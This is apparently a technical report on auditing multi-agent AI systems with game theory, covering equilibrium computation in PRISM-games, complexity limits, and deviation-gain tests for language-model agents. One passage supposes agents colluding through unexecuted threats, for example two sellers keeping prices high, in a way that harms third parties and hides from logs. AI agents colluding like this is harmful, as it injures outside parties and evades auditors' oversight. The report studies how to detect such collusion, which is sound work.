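Under this assumption, for any ε > 0 there is a number of steps n after which further play changes no player's expected payoff by more than ε, whatever the strategies. If the players follow an equilibrium of the game cut off after n steps, a player who departs from it gains nothing within those steps and at most ε afterwards, so its deviation gain at the start of the full game is at most ε.

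The tool doesn't fix n in advance. It uses value iteration, which repeats steps 3 and 4 until the sum of the values almost stops changing. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that the values always converge under the stopping assumption, but in some games they don't. Suppose two agents pass a bug report back and forth. Whoever holds the report can either file it, which ends the game, or pass it on. Each pass has a 10% chance of losing the report, in which case both agents fail. If agent 1 files it, agents 1 and 2 achieve their goals with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. If agent 2 files it, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, so each agent would rather the other filed it.

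Let agent 1 hold the report. With one step left, it files, and the sum is 1.4. With two steps left, it passes, because agent 2 will then have to file and agent 1 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The sum is then 1.08. With three steps left, agent 2 would pass the report straight back, so agent 1 can expect only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 from passing, and it files. The values alternate like this forever, even though the game satisfies the stopping assumption. The proof shows that the n-step games approach a limit, but its inference that their equilibrium payoffs do too is invalid.

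The strategies from a single iteration don't solve the problem either. In odd-numbered iterations both agents always file, and each would gain by passing. Yet the game has a simple equilibrium in which agent 1 always files and agent 2 always passes. In such cases, an auditor can set a long deadline and keep the strategies for every step. In this game 44 steps are enough for ε = 0.01, because the probability that the report survives 44 passes is below 0.01.

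Even when the values settle, they may be far from correct. The tool stops when the relative change between iterations is small, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that this gives no guaranteed error bound. For example, an agent that retries until it succeeds, with a one-in-a-million chance each time, eventually succeeds with probability 1. But a program that stops when the relative change falls below one in 100,000 would report about 0.09. Auditors often care about rare events, so a deadline is safer here too.

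### What state-by-state selection misses

With a deadline, the computation returns an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. Suppose two agents play the following game twice, seeing the result of the first round before the second, and each agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two rounds. In each round, an agent can cooperate (C), defect (D) or punish (P).

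| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | −1, −1 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
| **P** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The one-round game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, both agents defect; in the second, both punish; and in the third, both randomise between defecting and punishing, for an expected payoff of −0.2 each. Neither agent cooperates in any of them, so the welfare rule picks mutual defection in the second round. This adds 3 to every first-round payoff, which doesn't change how the payoffs compare, so the rule picks mutual defection again. The two agents' payoffs over both rounds total 12.

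The agents can do better by both cooperating in the first round, then defecting in the second if both cooperated and punishing if either did not. An agent that follows this plan gets 4 + 3 = 7. An agent that defects in the first round gets 5 + 0 = 5, and one that punishes in the first round gets −1. The threat to punish is credible because an agent that doesn't punish when the other does gets −1 instead of 0. The plan is therefore subgame-perfect, and the agents' payoffs total 14. No subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium has a higher total, because the first round adds at most 8 and the second, where the agents must play an equilibrium of the one-round game, adds at most 6.

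This doesn't fit the definition in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2020 paper, where a welfare-optimal equilibrium has the highest sum among all Nash equilibria and strategies may depend on the full history. A query for a subgame-perfect welfare-optimal equilibrium with a sum of at least 13 should therefore be true, but the algorithm computes 12 and reports false. For games without a deadline, their proof of optimality relies on the tool picking the best equilibrium in each one-round game, which the example shows is not enough.

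If the definition also required the equilibrium to be welfare-optimal from every later point, the agents would have to defect in the second round whatever happened in the first. That would remove the threat, and the agents could no longer reach the total of 14. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, which shares three of its authors with the 2020 paper, proves that some games have no equilibrium that is welfare-optimal from every point, and that the total found by working backwards can fall short of the best by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, if we add the same number M to the payoffs for mutual cooperation and to the payoff of a lone defector in the twice-played game, the algorithm still returns 12, while the plan with the threat yields 14 + 2M.

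The same paper gives an exact method for games with a deadline. It treats every possible history as a separate decision point and solves one large nonlinear programme for the strategies and values at all of them, maximising the total value at the start. Since the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, the paper adds an approximation called frozen subgame improvement. This starts from any subgame-perfect equilibrium, chooses one history, holds everything off that history fixed and optimises the rest. Each round returns an equilibrium with a total value at least as high as before.

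In a test with two cars and two parking spaces, each move carried a penalty of 1 and one car could earn a bonus of 5.5 by visiting a particular square. Working backwards gave a Nash equilibrium with a total of −5, and the approximation found one with −4.5. In a version with correlated equilibria and only six steps, working backwards sent one car to collect the bonus and left it too little time to park, whereas the approximation got both cars parked. The approximation can still get stuck, for example when it starts from mutual defection in the twice-played game. Cooperation then becomes stable only if the agents punish a defection by either of them, which means changing their responses to two different histories, and changing just one response brings no improvement.

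An auditor may care about the missed equilibrium because mutual cooperation could harm a third party, as when two sellers keep their prices high. The tool would report that the agents defect in both rounds and that no harm occurs. Adding the observer from the previous section, a player who has no choices and is rewarded for harm, wouldn't reveal the problem, because cooperation is not part of any equilibrium in the one-round games that the tool builds. Recording the first round in the state wouldn't help either, because the tool would solve the second round separately for each outcome of the first and pick mutual defection every time.

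An auditor working from logs can also miss such an equilibrium. As long as the threat works, no agent carries it out, so the logs show only cooperation. If the auditor builds the model only from logged actions, it will lack P. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium of each round, and the model predicts that the agents will never cooperate, though they do. An auditor who sees agents repeatedly passing up a gain should look for a threat missing from the model before concluding that they are irrational or kind.

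Keeping every equilibrium at every state would close the gap in principle. But *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), which uses the same backward method on games whose payoffs depend on the players' beliefs, notes that finding them all is generally intractable. It takes less computation to check whether any state after the first step has more than one equilibrium. If none does, later play can't depend on what anyone did before, and threats of this kind are impossible. The shared-tool game passes this check, so its three equilibria are the only subgame-perfect ones. With a third step it would fail, because two unfinished agents would have three equilibria after the first step, and each could reward or punish the other by the choice of who goes next.

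## How large a system can be checked

PRISM-games has computed a correlated equilibrium for five agents in a model with 1.8 million states, but it failed to find a welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium within half an hour for eight agents that each choose once between two actions. An audit can run into four obstacles: too many joint actions, too many supports (combinations of actions that the players might use with positive probability), too many states, or a question that is inherently hard to answer. For Nash equilibria with three or more players, the number of supports is usually the first obstacle. For correlated equilibria, it is the number of joint actions or states. The difficulty of the question matters most when the auditor asks about every equilibrium or sets no deadline.

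### Games with a single round

Kwiatkowska and colleagues published running times in 2022 for randomly generated one-round games, stopping each computation after 30 minutes. These are some of their times, in seconds, for finding a welfare-optimal equilibrium:

| Game | Players | Actions each | Joint actions | Supports | Nash | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,046,529 | 5.8 | 0.07 |
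| Majority voting | 3 | 4 | 64 | 3,375 | 25.8 | 0.08 |
| Covariant | 3 | 3 | 27 | 343 | 8.7 | 0.08 |
| Covariant | 3 | 4 | 64 | 3,375 | 598.5 | 0.08 |
| Covariant | 8 | 2 | 256 | 6,561 | over 1,800 | 0.3 |
| Covariant | 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 59,049 | over 1,800 | 1.2 |
| Covariant | 8 | 3 | 6,561 | 5,764,801 | over 1,800 | 22.8 |

A game with three players and four actions each has 4³ = 64 joint actions, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues report 81, which is 3⁴. They also list five players for the second majority voting game, but its 3,375 supports are consistent with only three players.

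A player with k actions can use any non-empty subset of them, which gives 2ᵏ − 1 possibilities. Each player's subset can be paired with any choice of subsets by the others, so n players with k actions each have (2ᵏ − 1)ⁿ possible supports. For three players with four actions each, that is 15³ = 3,375.

The running time depends on the number of players as well as the number of supports. The two-player game with over a million supports took 5.8 seconds, because PRISM-games has a better method for two players than checking each support in turn. With more players, the conditions for each support contain products of the other players' probabilities, with two factors for three players and up to seven for eight. The eight-player game with two actions has less than twice as many supports as the game that took 598.5 seconds, but it was unfinished after three times as long.

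Fair correlated equilibria are slower to compute than welfare-optimal ones. All three covariant games with eight or ten players timed out under the fairness rule.

### A team of twenty agents

For 20 agents, the formulas give these sizes, assuming that the payoff table stores 20 payoffs of eight bytes for each joint action:

| Actions each | Joint actions | Payoff table | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
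| 2 | 1.0 million | 0.17 gigabytes | 3.5 billion |
| 3 | 3.5 billion | 560 gigabytes | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 176 terabytes | 3 × 10²³ |

If each support took as long to check as in the three-player games with four actions, checking 3.5 billion of them would take ten months at the majority voting rate and 20 years at the covariant rate. These estimates are optimistic because the work per support grows with the number of players, and they cover only one round with two actions per agent. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about six more agents with two actions each in the same time, or two or three more with four actions each.

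The linear programme for correlated equilibria would have about a million unknowns for 20 agents with two actions each. Extrapolating from the running times at 1,024 and 6,561 joint actions suggests that solving it would take around 20 hours. That is a long way to extrapolate, but the task doesn't look hopeless. With four actions per agent, even storing the payoff table would be a problem. Real agents have many more actions than that. RepairAgent has 14 tools, and 20 agents with that many tools each would have about 8 × 10²² joint actions.

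### Games with many states

A game that unfolds over time contains a one-round game for every state where somebody has a choice. Kwiatkowska and colleagues allowed two hours for each computation. Their times for welfare-optimal equilibria include the following, again in seconds:

| Model | Players | States | Nash | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, expected time | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 |
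| ALOHA with a deadline | 4 | 159,892 | 1,027.5 | 224.5 |
| ALOHA with a deadline | 5 | 1,797,742 | not reported | 4,936.8 |
| Power control | 2 | 32,812 | 564.5 | 177.9 |
| Public good | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 | 35.3 |

Correlated equilibria were between 2 and 18 times faster to compute here, compared with more than 7,000 times faster in the covariant game with three players and four actions. The speedup is probably smaller here because players have few choices in most states. The five-user ALOHA model averages fewer than three transitions per state, since users who are waiting to resend have no choice.

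The number of states is a poor guide to running time. The four-player public good game has 391,961 states, but its players decide only three times, with 3⁴ = 81 joint actions each time. Only 1 + 81 + 81² = 6,643 states involve a decision, and the rest are final results. PRISM-games solved the four-player game at each of these decision states in about 11 milliseconds, but it took 8.7 seconds to solve a random game with only three players. The public good game's structured payoffs probably let the solver discard most supports immediately. An auditor should therefore time the tool on a small version of the actual model instead of relying on published benchmarks.

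Model size still becomes a problem as the number of agents grows. Going from four to five users in the ALOHA model with a deadline multiplied the number of states by 11. If each additional user did the same, ten users would need about 320 billion states. The fairness rule reaches its limit with smaller models. It timed out on the five-user model and took 2,401.9 seconds on the two-player investor game, compared with 47.5 seconds for the welfare rule.

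### Why finding equilibria is hard

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, but finding one can be hard. This task belongs to a class of problems called PPAD. The standard example is End-of-Line, in which two small circuits describe a very large network of paths by computing the points before and after any given point. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but the path to it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, as *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) recounts. A fast method for finding one would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class.

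Finding an equilibrium with a particular property is harder still. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs above a given level. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that it is NP-hard even to find an equilibrium whose total payoff is within a fixed factor of the best equilibrium's. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff can therefore be hard even when another equilibrium is obvious. By contrast, checking whether existing strategies form an equilibrium requires no search through supports.

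The guarantees of known polynomial-time algorithms for approximate equilibria are too loose for an audit. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best of these algorithms guarantee only that no player can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating in a two-player game, or 0.5 in a three-player game (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*). In the shared-tool game, if both agents always use the tool, they are certain to collide, but each could gain only 0.2 by waiting in the first step, so this profile would count as a 0.31-equilibrium.

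Weakening the rationality requirement doesn't make the problem easy either, even if players must only avoid their worst response to the others. *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that any solution concept with this guarantee is as intractable as Nash equilibrium without randomisation.

A linear programme can find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 that for many games with a compact description, such as those in which each player interacts with only a few neighbours, an algorithm can find some correlated equilibrium without writing out the table. Finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for many of these games, and an auditor looking for the worst one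 faces the same kind of optimisation problem.

Finding a correlated equilibrium can also become hard when a game is played over time. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that, in stochastic games where later payoffs count for less, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the plan must be stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. This result does not apply to working backwards from a deadline, because the plan may then also depend on how much time is left.

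Some questions have no general algorithm. One is whether a stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff lies within a given interval. Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak proved early undecidability results for questions of this type. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* notes that the problem is undecidable for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria when players may randomise, even if all payoffs come at the end of the game. An auditor's question can easily take this form. If the observer from earlier now receives a payoff of 1 when a collision occurs, then whether agents at an equilibrium can collide more than a quarter of the time is a question about the observer's expected payoff. PRISM-games doesn't answer it because it keeps only one equilibrium per state.

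The thesis also identifies an easier case. If every player is extremely risk-averse and judges a strategy profile by the worst payoff it might bring, the problem becomes NP-complete. But an auditor would need evidence that the agents evaluate risk this way.

### The cost of checking every equilibrium

Rational verification has its own limits. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, compare the cost of E-Nash for different types of goals and properties, in games without chance or randomised strategies:

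| Agents' goals | Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Long-run average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can take something like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps on its worst inputs of size n. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time. Ordinary model checking of LTL properties is also PSPACE-complete, so with GR(1) goals, checking a property over equilibria is no longer in a harder class than ordinary model checking.

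GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for statements of the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then those conditions keep recurring", such as "if the server keeps coming back online, agent 1 keeps getting a turn". It can also express "the record is never corrupted" if the model contains a flag that switches on at the first corruption and never switches off. The record then stays intact exactly when "the flag is off" keeps recurring. The same method works for an agent whose goal is to finish its job once. Auditors who can express all their goals and properties in GR(1) should do so, because their problem then falls in the third row of the table instead of the first.

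Finding an equilibrium with a given outcome can also be harder than finding any equilibrium at all. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) studies turn-based games without chance. If each player wants to reach certain states or to stay within them, a polynomial-time algorithm constructs a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose strategies need no memory. But deciding whether there is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation in which chosen players achieve their goals is NP-complete, and the same problem for subgame-perfect equilibria is PSPACE-complete. An auditor usually needs to know whether an equilibrium with a particular outcome exists, because the algorithm may construct a harmless equilibrium even when a harmful one exists.

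*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) allows much more general goals. A small automaton reads two possible runs side by side and determines whether a player prefers the second. The preferences can be circular, which may suit agents that have no consistent payoff function. Deciding whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, whereas the best earlier algorithm needed doubly exponential time. Suppose a company controls one agent and wants a property to hold in every equilibrium of the others. Checking whether a given program for that agent ensures this is PSPACE-complete. Whether any such program exists is undecidable, so the company may be able to verify a program even though no general method can find one.

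These results assume that every agent sees the whole state. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that rational verification with imperfect information is undecidable. This is a problem for audits of language-model agents, which rarely see the whole state.

### Which limits survived October 2026

Some of the theoretical limits on finding equilibria assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of short conditions, needs at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted ETH on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation the next day in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to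 a multiple of n log log n / √(log n).

This affects what theorists can prove about approximating the best equilibrium. In *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) showed that, if ETH holds, finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff in a two-player game with N actions per player takes roughly N to the power of log N time. They derived similar bounds for maximising or minimising one player's payoff. ETH no longer supports any of these bounds. But nobody has found a faster way to compute equilibria as a result, and Fortnow stresses that a false hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

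A slightly weaker version of the bounds probably still holds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. The paper shows that many ETH-based bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Its examples don't include equilibria, but the argument carries over. The proofs for equilibria turn a formula with n variables into a game with about N = 2^√n actions, so log N is about √n. An algorithm that solved the game in time N^((log N)^(1−c)), which equals 2^((log N)^(2−c)), would therefore solve 3-SAT in time of about 2^(n^(1−c/2)), which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out.

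The bound for finding any approximate equilibrium has a different basis. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) assumes an analogue of ETH for PPAD, which says that End-of-Line takes exponential time. The October algorithms apply to End-of-Line, because it can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula of similar size, but Deng and colleagues note that they save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, which the original assumption already allows for. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states that, by Rubinstein's theorem, a substantially faster algorithm for approximate equilibria would solve End-of-Line in time 2 to the power of n^(1−c) for some c > 0. The October algorithms don't achieve that, so Rubinstein's bound still holds.

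Later work has strengthened Rubinstein's bound. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the best known algorithm for two-player games, which takes roughly N to the power of (log N)/ε² time, is close to optimal as the tolerance ε shrinks. The proof uses the same assumption about End-of-Line and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD, which OpenAI has since proved. Deng and colleagues extend Rubinstein's bound to any fixed tolerance below 1, provided the game has enough players.

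| Result | What it assumes | Affected by the refutation? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a Nash equilibrium has no polynomial-time algorithm | PPAD contains problems without one | No |
| Finding a welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | No |
| Approximating the best equilibrium takes about N^(log N) time | ETH | Yes, but a slightly weaker bound follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
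| Finding any approximate equilibrium takes about N^(log N) time | ETH for PPAD | No |
| Rational verification with LTL takes doubly exponential time | Nothing | No |
| Some questions about stochastic games are undecidable | Nothing | No |

Rubinstein also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that finding an approximate equilibrium of an n-player game can take a number of lookups exponential in n if the algorithm can learn the payoffs only by looking up one joint action at a time. This limit applies to an auditor who has no formula for the payoffs and measures them by running the agents.

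None of this changes what an auditor can compute today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does no more than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. The N^(log N) bounds also matter little for small games. With 100 actions per player and ε = 0.05, (log N)/ε² is about 1,800, so the best known algorithm would be useless. The number of supports and states makes an audit infeasible long before these bounds apply.

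### Making a large system checkable

Checking correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria often saves the most time. If a claim holds for every correlated equilibrium, it also holds for every Nash equilibrium, because the correlated equilibria include all the Nash equilibria. If the claim fails, though, the equilibrium that violates it may need a signal that the agents don't have.

Symmetry can save even more. Suppose 20 interchangeable agents share the record from the first section. If exactly one agent writes, it earns 3 and the others earn 1 each. Otherwise nobody earns anything. There are over a million joint actions, but each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others write, so 40 numbers describe the whole game. If every agent writes with probability p, writing and waiting are equally good when

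3(1 − p)¹⁹ = 19p(1 − p)¹⁸, so p = 3/22 or p = 1.

In the first of these equilibria, the agents corrupt the record with probability 0.78. In the second, they all write, and no agent can prevent the corruption by waiting.

This shortcut assumes that all agents use the same strategy, so it misses most of the equilibria. For any group of m agents, there is an equilibrium in which each member writes with probability 3/(m + 2) and everyone else waits. With 2²⁰ − 1 possible groups, the game has over a million equilibria, including 20 in which only one agent writes and the record stays intact.

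An auditor can cover all correlated equilibria with a small linear programme. Randomly shuffling the agents' roles before the signal sends its recommendations turns any correlated equilibrium into another with the same probability of corruption, so the programme needs only 21 unknowns, q(0) to q(20), where q(m) is the probability that the signal sends "write" to m randomly chosen agents. Agents obey "write" if 3q(1) ≥ 2q(2), and "wait" if 19q(1) ≥ 60q(0). Under these conditions, the probability of corruption can be anything from 0 to 1. Copies of one language model are natural candidates for this method, but different prompts or tools would break the symmetry.

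If agents really do cooperate, merging them into coalitions helps because it reduces the number of players. Six agents with two actions each can be merged into two coalitions of three, which gives two players with eight actions each. A two-player voting game of that size took 0.4 seconds. The number of joint actions stays at 64, so merging doesn't help if the payoff table is already too large.

If the number of steps is fixed, even the hardest questions are decidable in principle, because the game has finitely many histories and its equilibria are the solutions of a finite set of polynomial conditions. Solving those conditions exactly is practical only for very small games. Working backwards through the states takes much less computation, and if the states don't have to record the history, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the work.

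The auditor can also merge similar states. If agents share a pool of 10,000 credits, replacing the exact balance with "plenty", "low" or "empty" can shrink the model by a factor of more than 3,000. In ordinary model checking, an auditor can still use a simplified model that allows extra behaviour to prove that something never happens. This doesn't work for equilibria, because an extra action can give an agent a reason to deviate and so remove a harmful equilibrium from the model. Leaving out an action can create an equilibrium that the real agents would abandon. The auditor can test the simplification by dividing the balance into more levels and checking whether the worst collision probability changes.

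## Testing whether given agents are at an equilibrium

An auditor who already has the agents only needs to check whether any of them could raise its own expected payoff by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. This avoids having to search for equilibria. Because the others' behaviour is fixed, each check is a problem with one decision-maker, so the number of supports, which stopped PRISM-games at eight players, no longer matters.

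### Measuring the deviation gain

Researchers usually call the strategy that an existing agent follows its policy. The test has five steps:

1. Pick an agent i and fix the policies of all the others.
2. Compute agent i's expected payoff under its own policy.
3. Compute the highest expected payoff that any strategy could give agent i.
4. Subtract the payoff under the policy from the highest payoff. The difference is agent i's deviation gain.
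5. Repeat for every agent and report the largest gain.

Finding the best strategy is manageable because the other agents now behave like part of the environment. If agent i takes the action aᵢ in state s, the probability of moving to s′ is

P(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ σ₋ᵢ(s)(a₋ᵢ) · δ(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))(s′),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions, and σ₋ᵢ(s)(a₋ᵢ) is the probability that their policies produce a₋ᵢ. This is a Markov decision process. If the game has a deadline, the auditor can solve it by working backwards, taking the best action in each state instead of solving a one-round game there.

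Suppose both agents in the shared-tool game use the tool with probability 0.9 in the first step, and always use it in the second if they are unfinished. Only the first step can be improved, because using the tool is always best in the last. With the first-step payoffs computed earlier, an agent's expected payoffs against the other agent's policy are

- using: 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.516
- waiting: 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.632
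- the agent's own policy: 0.9 × 0.516 + 0.1 × 0.632 ≈ 0.528

The deviation gain is 0.632 − 0.528, or about 0.10, for each agent. The agents are not at an equilibrium, since each could raise its payoff by about a fifth by changing only its own strategy.

The number doesn't predict what will happen if the agents adapt. If one agent switches to waiting in the first step, the collision probability falls from 0.86 to 0.28. If both make the same switch, they are certain to collide in the second step, and each has only a 0.20 probability of finishing.

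A small deviation gain also does not mean that the agents are safe. In the randomised equilibrium, the deviation gain is zero but the collision probability is 0.71. Two agents that strictly alternate, with agent 1 using the tool only in the first step and agent 2 only in the second, never collide. Each finishes with probability 0.8, and the sum of these probabilities is higher than in any equilibrium. But each agent could raise its own probability to 0.84, agent 1 by trying again after a failure and agent 2 by using the tool in both steps. An auditor who required a deviation gain of zero would therefore reject the alternating pair and accept the randomised one.

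The test also works for correlated equilibria. The auditor assumes that the other agents follow their recommendations and adds agent i's own recommendation to the state, so that the agent's best response can depend on it.

### Policies written as finite machines

Rajasekaran and Vardi work out how hard the test is when each policy is a finite machine that reads the current state of the game, updates a finite memory by a fixed rule and outputs a probability for each action. The game lasts a fixed number of steps, each agent wants to reach one of its goal states, and at most a constant number b of agents choose at once. Without this limit on b, the transition table would grow exponentially with the number of agents, and an algorithm could look fast only because its input was so large.

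The test has to track every agent's memory. Twenty agents with four memory states each have 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of memory states, before counting the states of the game. Building and solving a decision process this large takes exponential time. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time on some inputs. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, so this stronger concept is easier to check unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal.

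One local change is always enough to expose a failure of subgame perfection. If an agent could do better from some point in the game, there is a latest step at which its policy makes a choice that isn't the best available. Everything it does after that step is already optimal, so replacing that one choice with a single fixed action raises its payoff from there. A checker can therefore guess the state and the action, then compare the agent's probability of success with and without the change, without having to write down a complete alternative strategy.

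A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains measured from the start of the game, and an agent may need to change several choices at once to make such a gain. Suppose an agent finishes its job with probability 0.75 by the usual route. A shortcut would succeed for certain if the agent made two correct choices in a row, but its policy would get both wrong. The agent gains only if it takes the shortcut and corrects both choices. A single change is enough to show that the policy fails the subgame-perfect check, because after a correct first choice on the shortcut, correcting the second raises the probability of success from 0 to 1.

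Agents' strategies can also fail a check of local changes and still form a Nash equilibrium. In the computing-budget game from the first section, such a check would reject agent 2's empty threat to crash the job, although the threat is part of a Nash equilibrium.

The proof that the Nash check is hard relies on a very small gain from deviating. In the proof, n agents simulate a computer with n memory cells, and one more agent chooses between starting the simulation and taking a payoff of 1 − 0.25^(F−1), where F is the number of steps. Starting gives this agent a payoff of 1 if it can make the computation always accept, and at most 1 − 0.5^(F−1) otherwise. The only possible gain is therefore 0.25^(F−1), and F grows exponentially with n. An auditor who tolerates gains up to 0.01 would ignore a gain this small, so the proof doesn't show whether a check with that tolerance is equally hard.

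The gains from local changes also give an upper limit on the deviation gain. Any strategy can be reached from the agent's policy by changing one step at a time, so the total gain can't exceed the sum of the largest local gains at each step. If no local change in a 50-step game gains more than 0.001 in any state, no strategy gains more than 0.05. The auditor has to check every state that a deviating agent could reach, including states the agents never visit now.

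Checking for an equilibrium can be much easier in games without chance. Brice and colleagues study turn-based games in which one machine describes the whole profile, so the input already contains every combination of the agents' memories. Checking for a Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium then takes polynomial time for four of the five kinds of payoff they consider. For the fifth, energy games, in which each player tries to keep a resource from running out, the check is coNP-complete. With the more general preferences that Bruyère and colleagues allow, checking for a Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete.

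### Agents that are neural networks or language models

If a task is small enough, an auditor can query a language model to reconstruct its policy, which isn't available as a small machine. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn each state into a prompt, read the chosen action from the reply and follow its possible results to new states until no more appear. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of a failure, such as a taxi running out of fuel. They applied the method to open models on small tasks, including a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. It covers a single agent, but an auditor could use it to tabulate each agent's policy before running the deviation test.

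The method assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the current state. An agent that sees the full transcript may answer differently after each history, so the auditor has to query it for every history, and the number of histories usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Gross and colleagues also fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. In a game, this can give the wrong answer. For the two agents that use the tool with probability 0.9 in the first step, the correct gain is 0.10, but no choice of seeds gives that value. If the seeds are chosen independently, there is an 81% chance that both agents always use the tool, and the test reports a gain of 0.20. There is an 18% chance that one uses it and the other waits, which looks like an exact equilibrium. In the remaining 1% of cases, both wait and the test reports a gain of 0.64.

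The auditor should therefore leave the random seed unfixed, repeat each query and count the replies. If an agent answers "use" in 90 of 100 trials, its true probability of using the tool is probably between 0.84 and 0.96. If its opponent is known to use the tool with probability 0.9, the deviation gain is then between about 0.06 and 0.15.

Dantas and colleagues describe verification systems that treat the language model as an oracle that could return any answer. This suits worst-case analysis but can't measure a deviation gain, which depends on how often the other agents choose each action.

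*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) goes further and argues that analytical tools are not feasible for games among language-model agents, which leaves only experiments. This is fair for agents that browse the web, write code and negotiate in free text, but too pessimistic for tasks small enough to query the agents in each state.

### Searching for a profitable deviation

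When there are too many states to solve the decision process exactly, the auditor can train a new agent to do as well as possible against the existing ones. Researchers developed this approach for two-player zero-sum games, where they call the result exploitability. It is the average of the two players' deviation gains.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, fix one player's policy and train the other with a combination of reinforcement learning and tree search. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, their neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of the true value. They also tested it on a large version of Texas hold'em against three simple strategies whose weaknesses are known exactly. For comparison, they list results for local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead. The numbers are winnings in big blinds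 per game, added over both seats:

| Opponent | Best possible | Trained responder | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method misses about a third of the possible winnings against one opponent and almost nothing against the others. The deviation gain is a maximum over all strategies, and a search tries only some of them, so the best strategy it finds gives only a lower bound on the gain. Finding a profitable deviation proves that the agents are not at an equilibrium, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they are, because the search may have been too weak to find a deviation that exists.

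Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In chess, their responder learned to beat a version saved after 50,000 batches of training, but not the versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Local best response also failed to win anything from the poker program in *DeepStack* (2017), whose developers acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might succeed.

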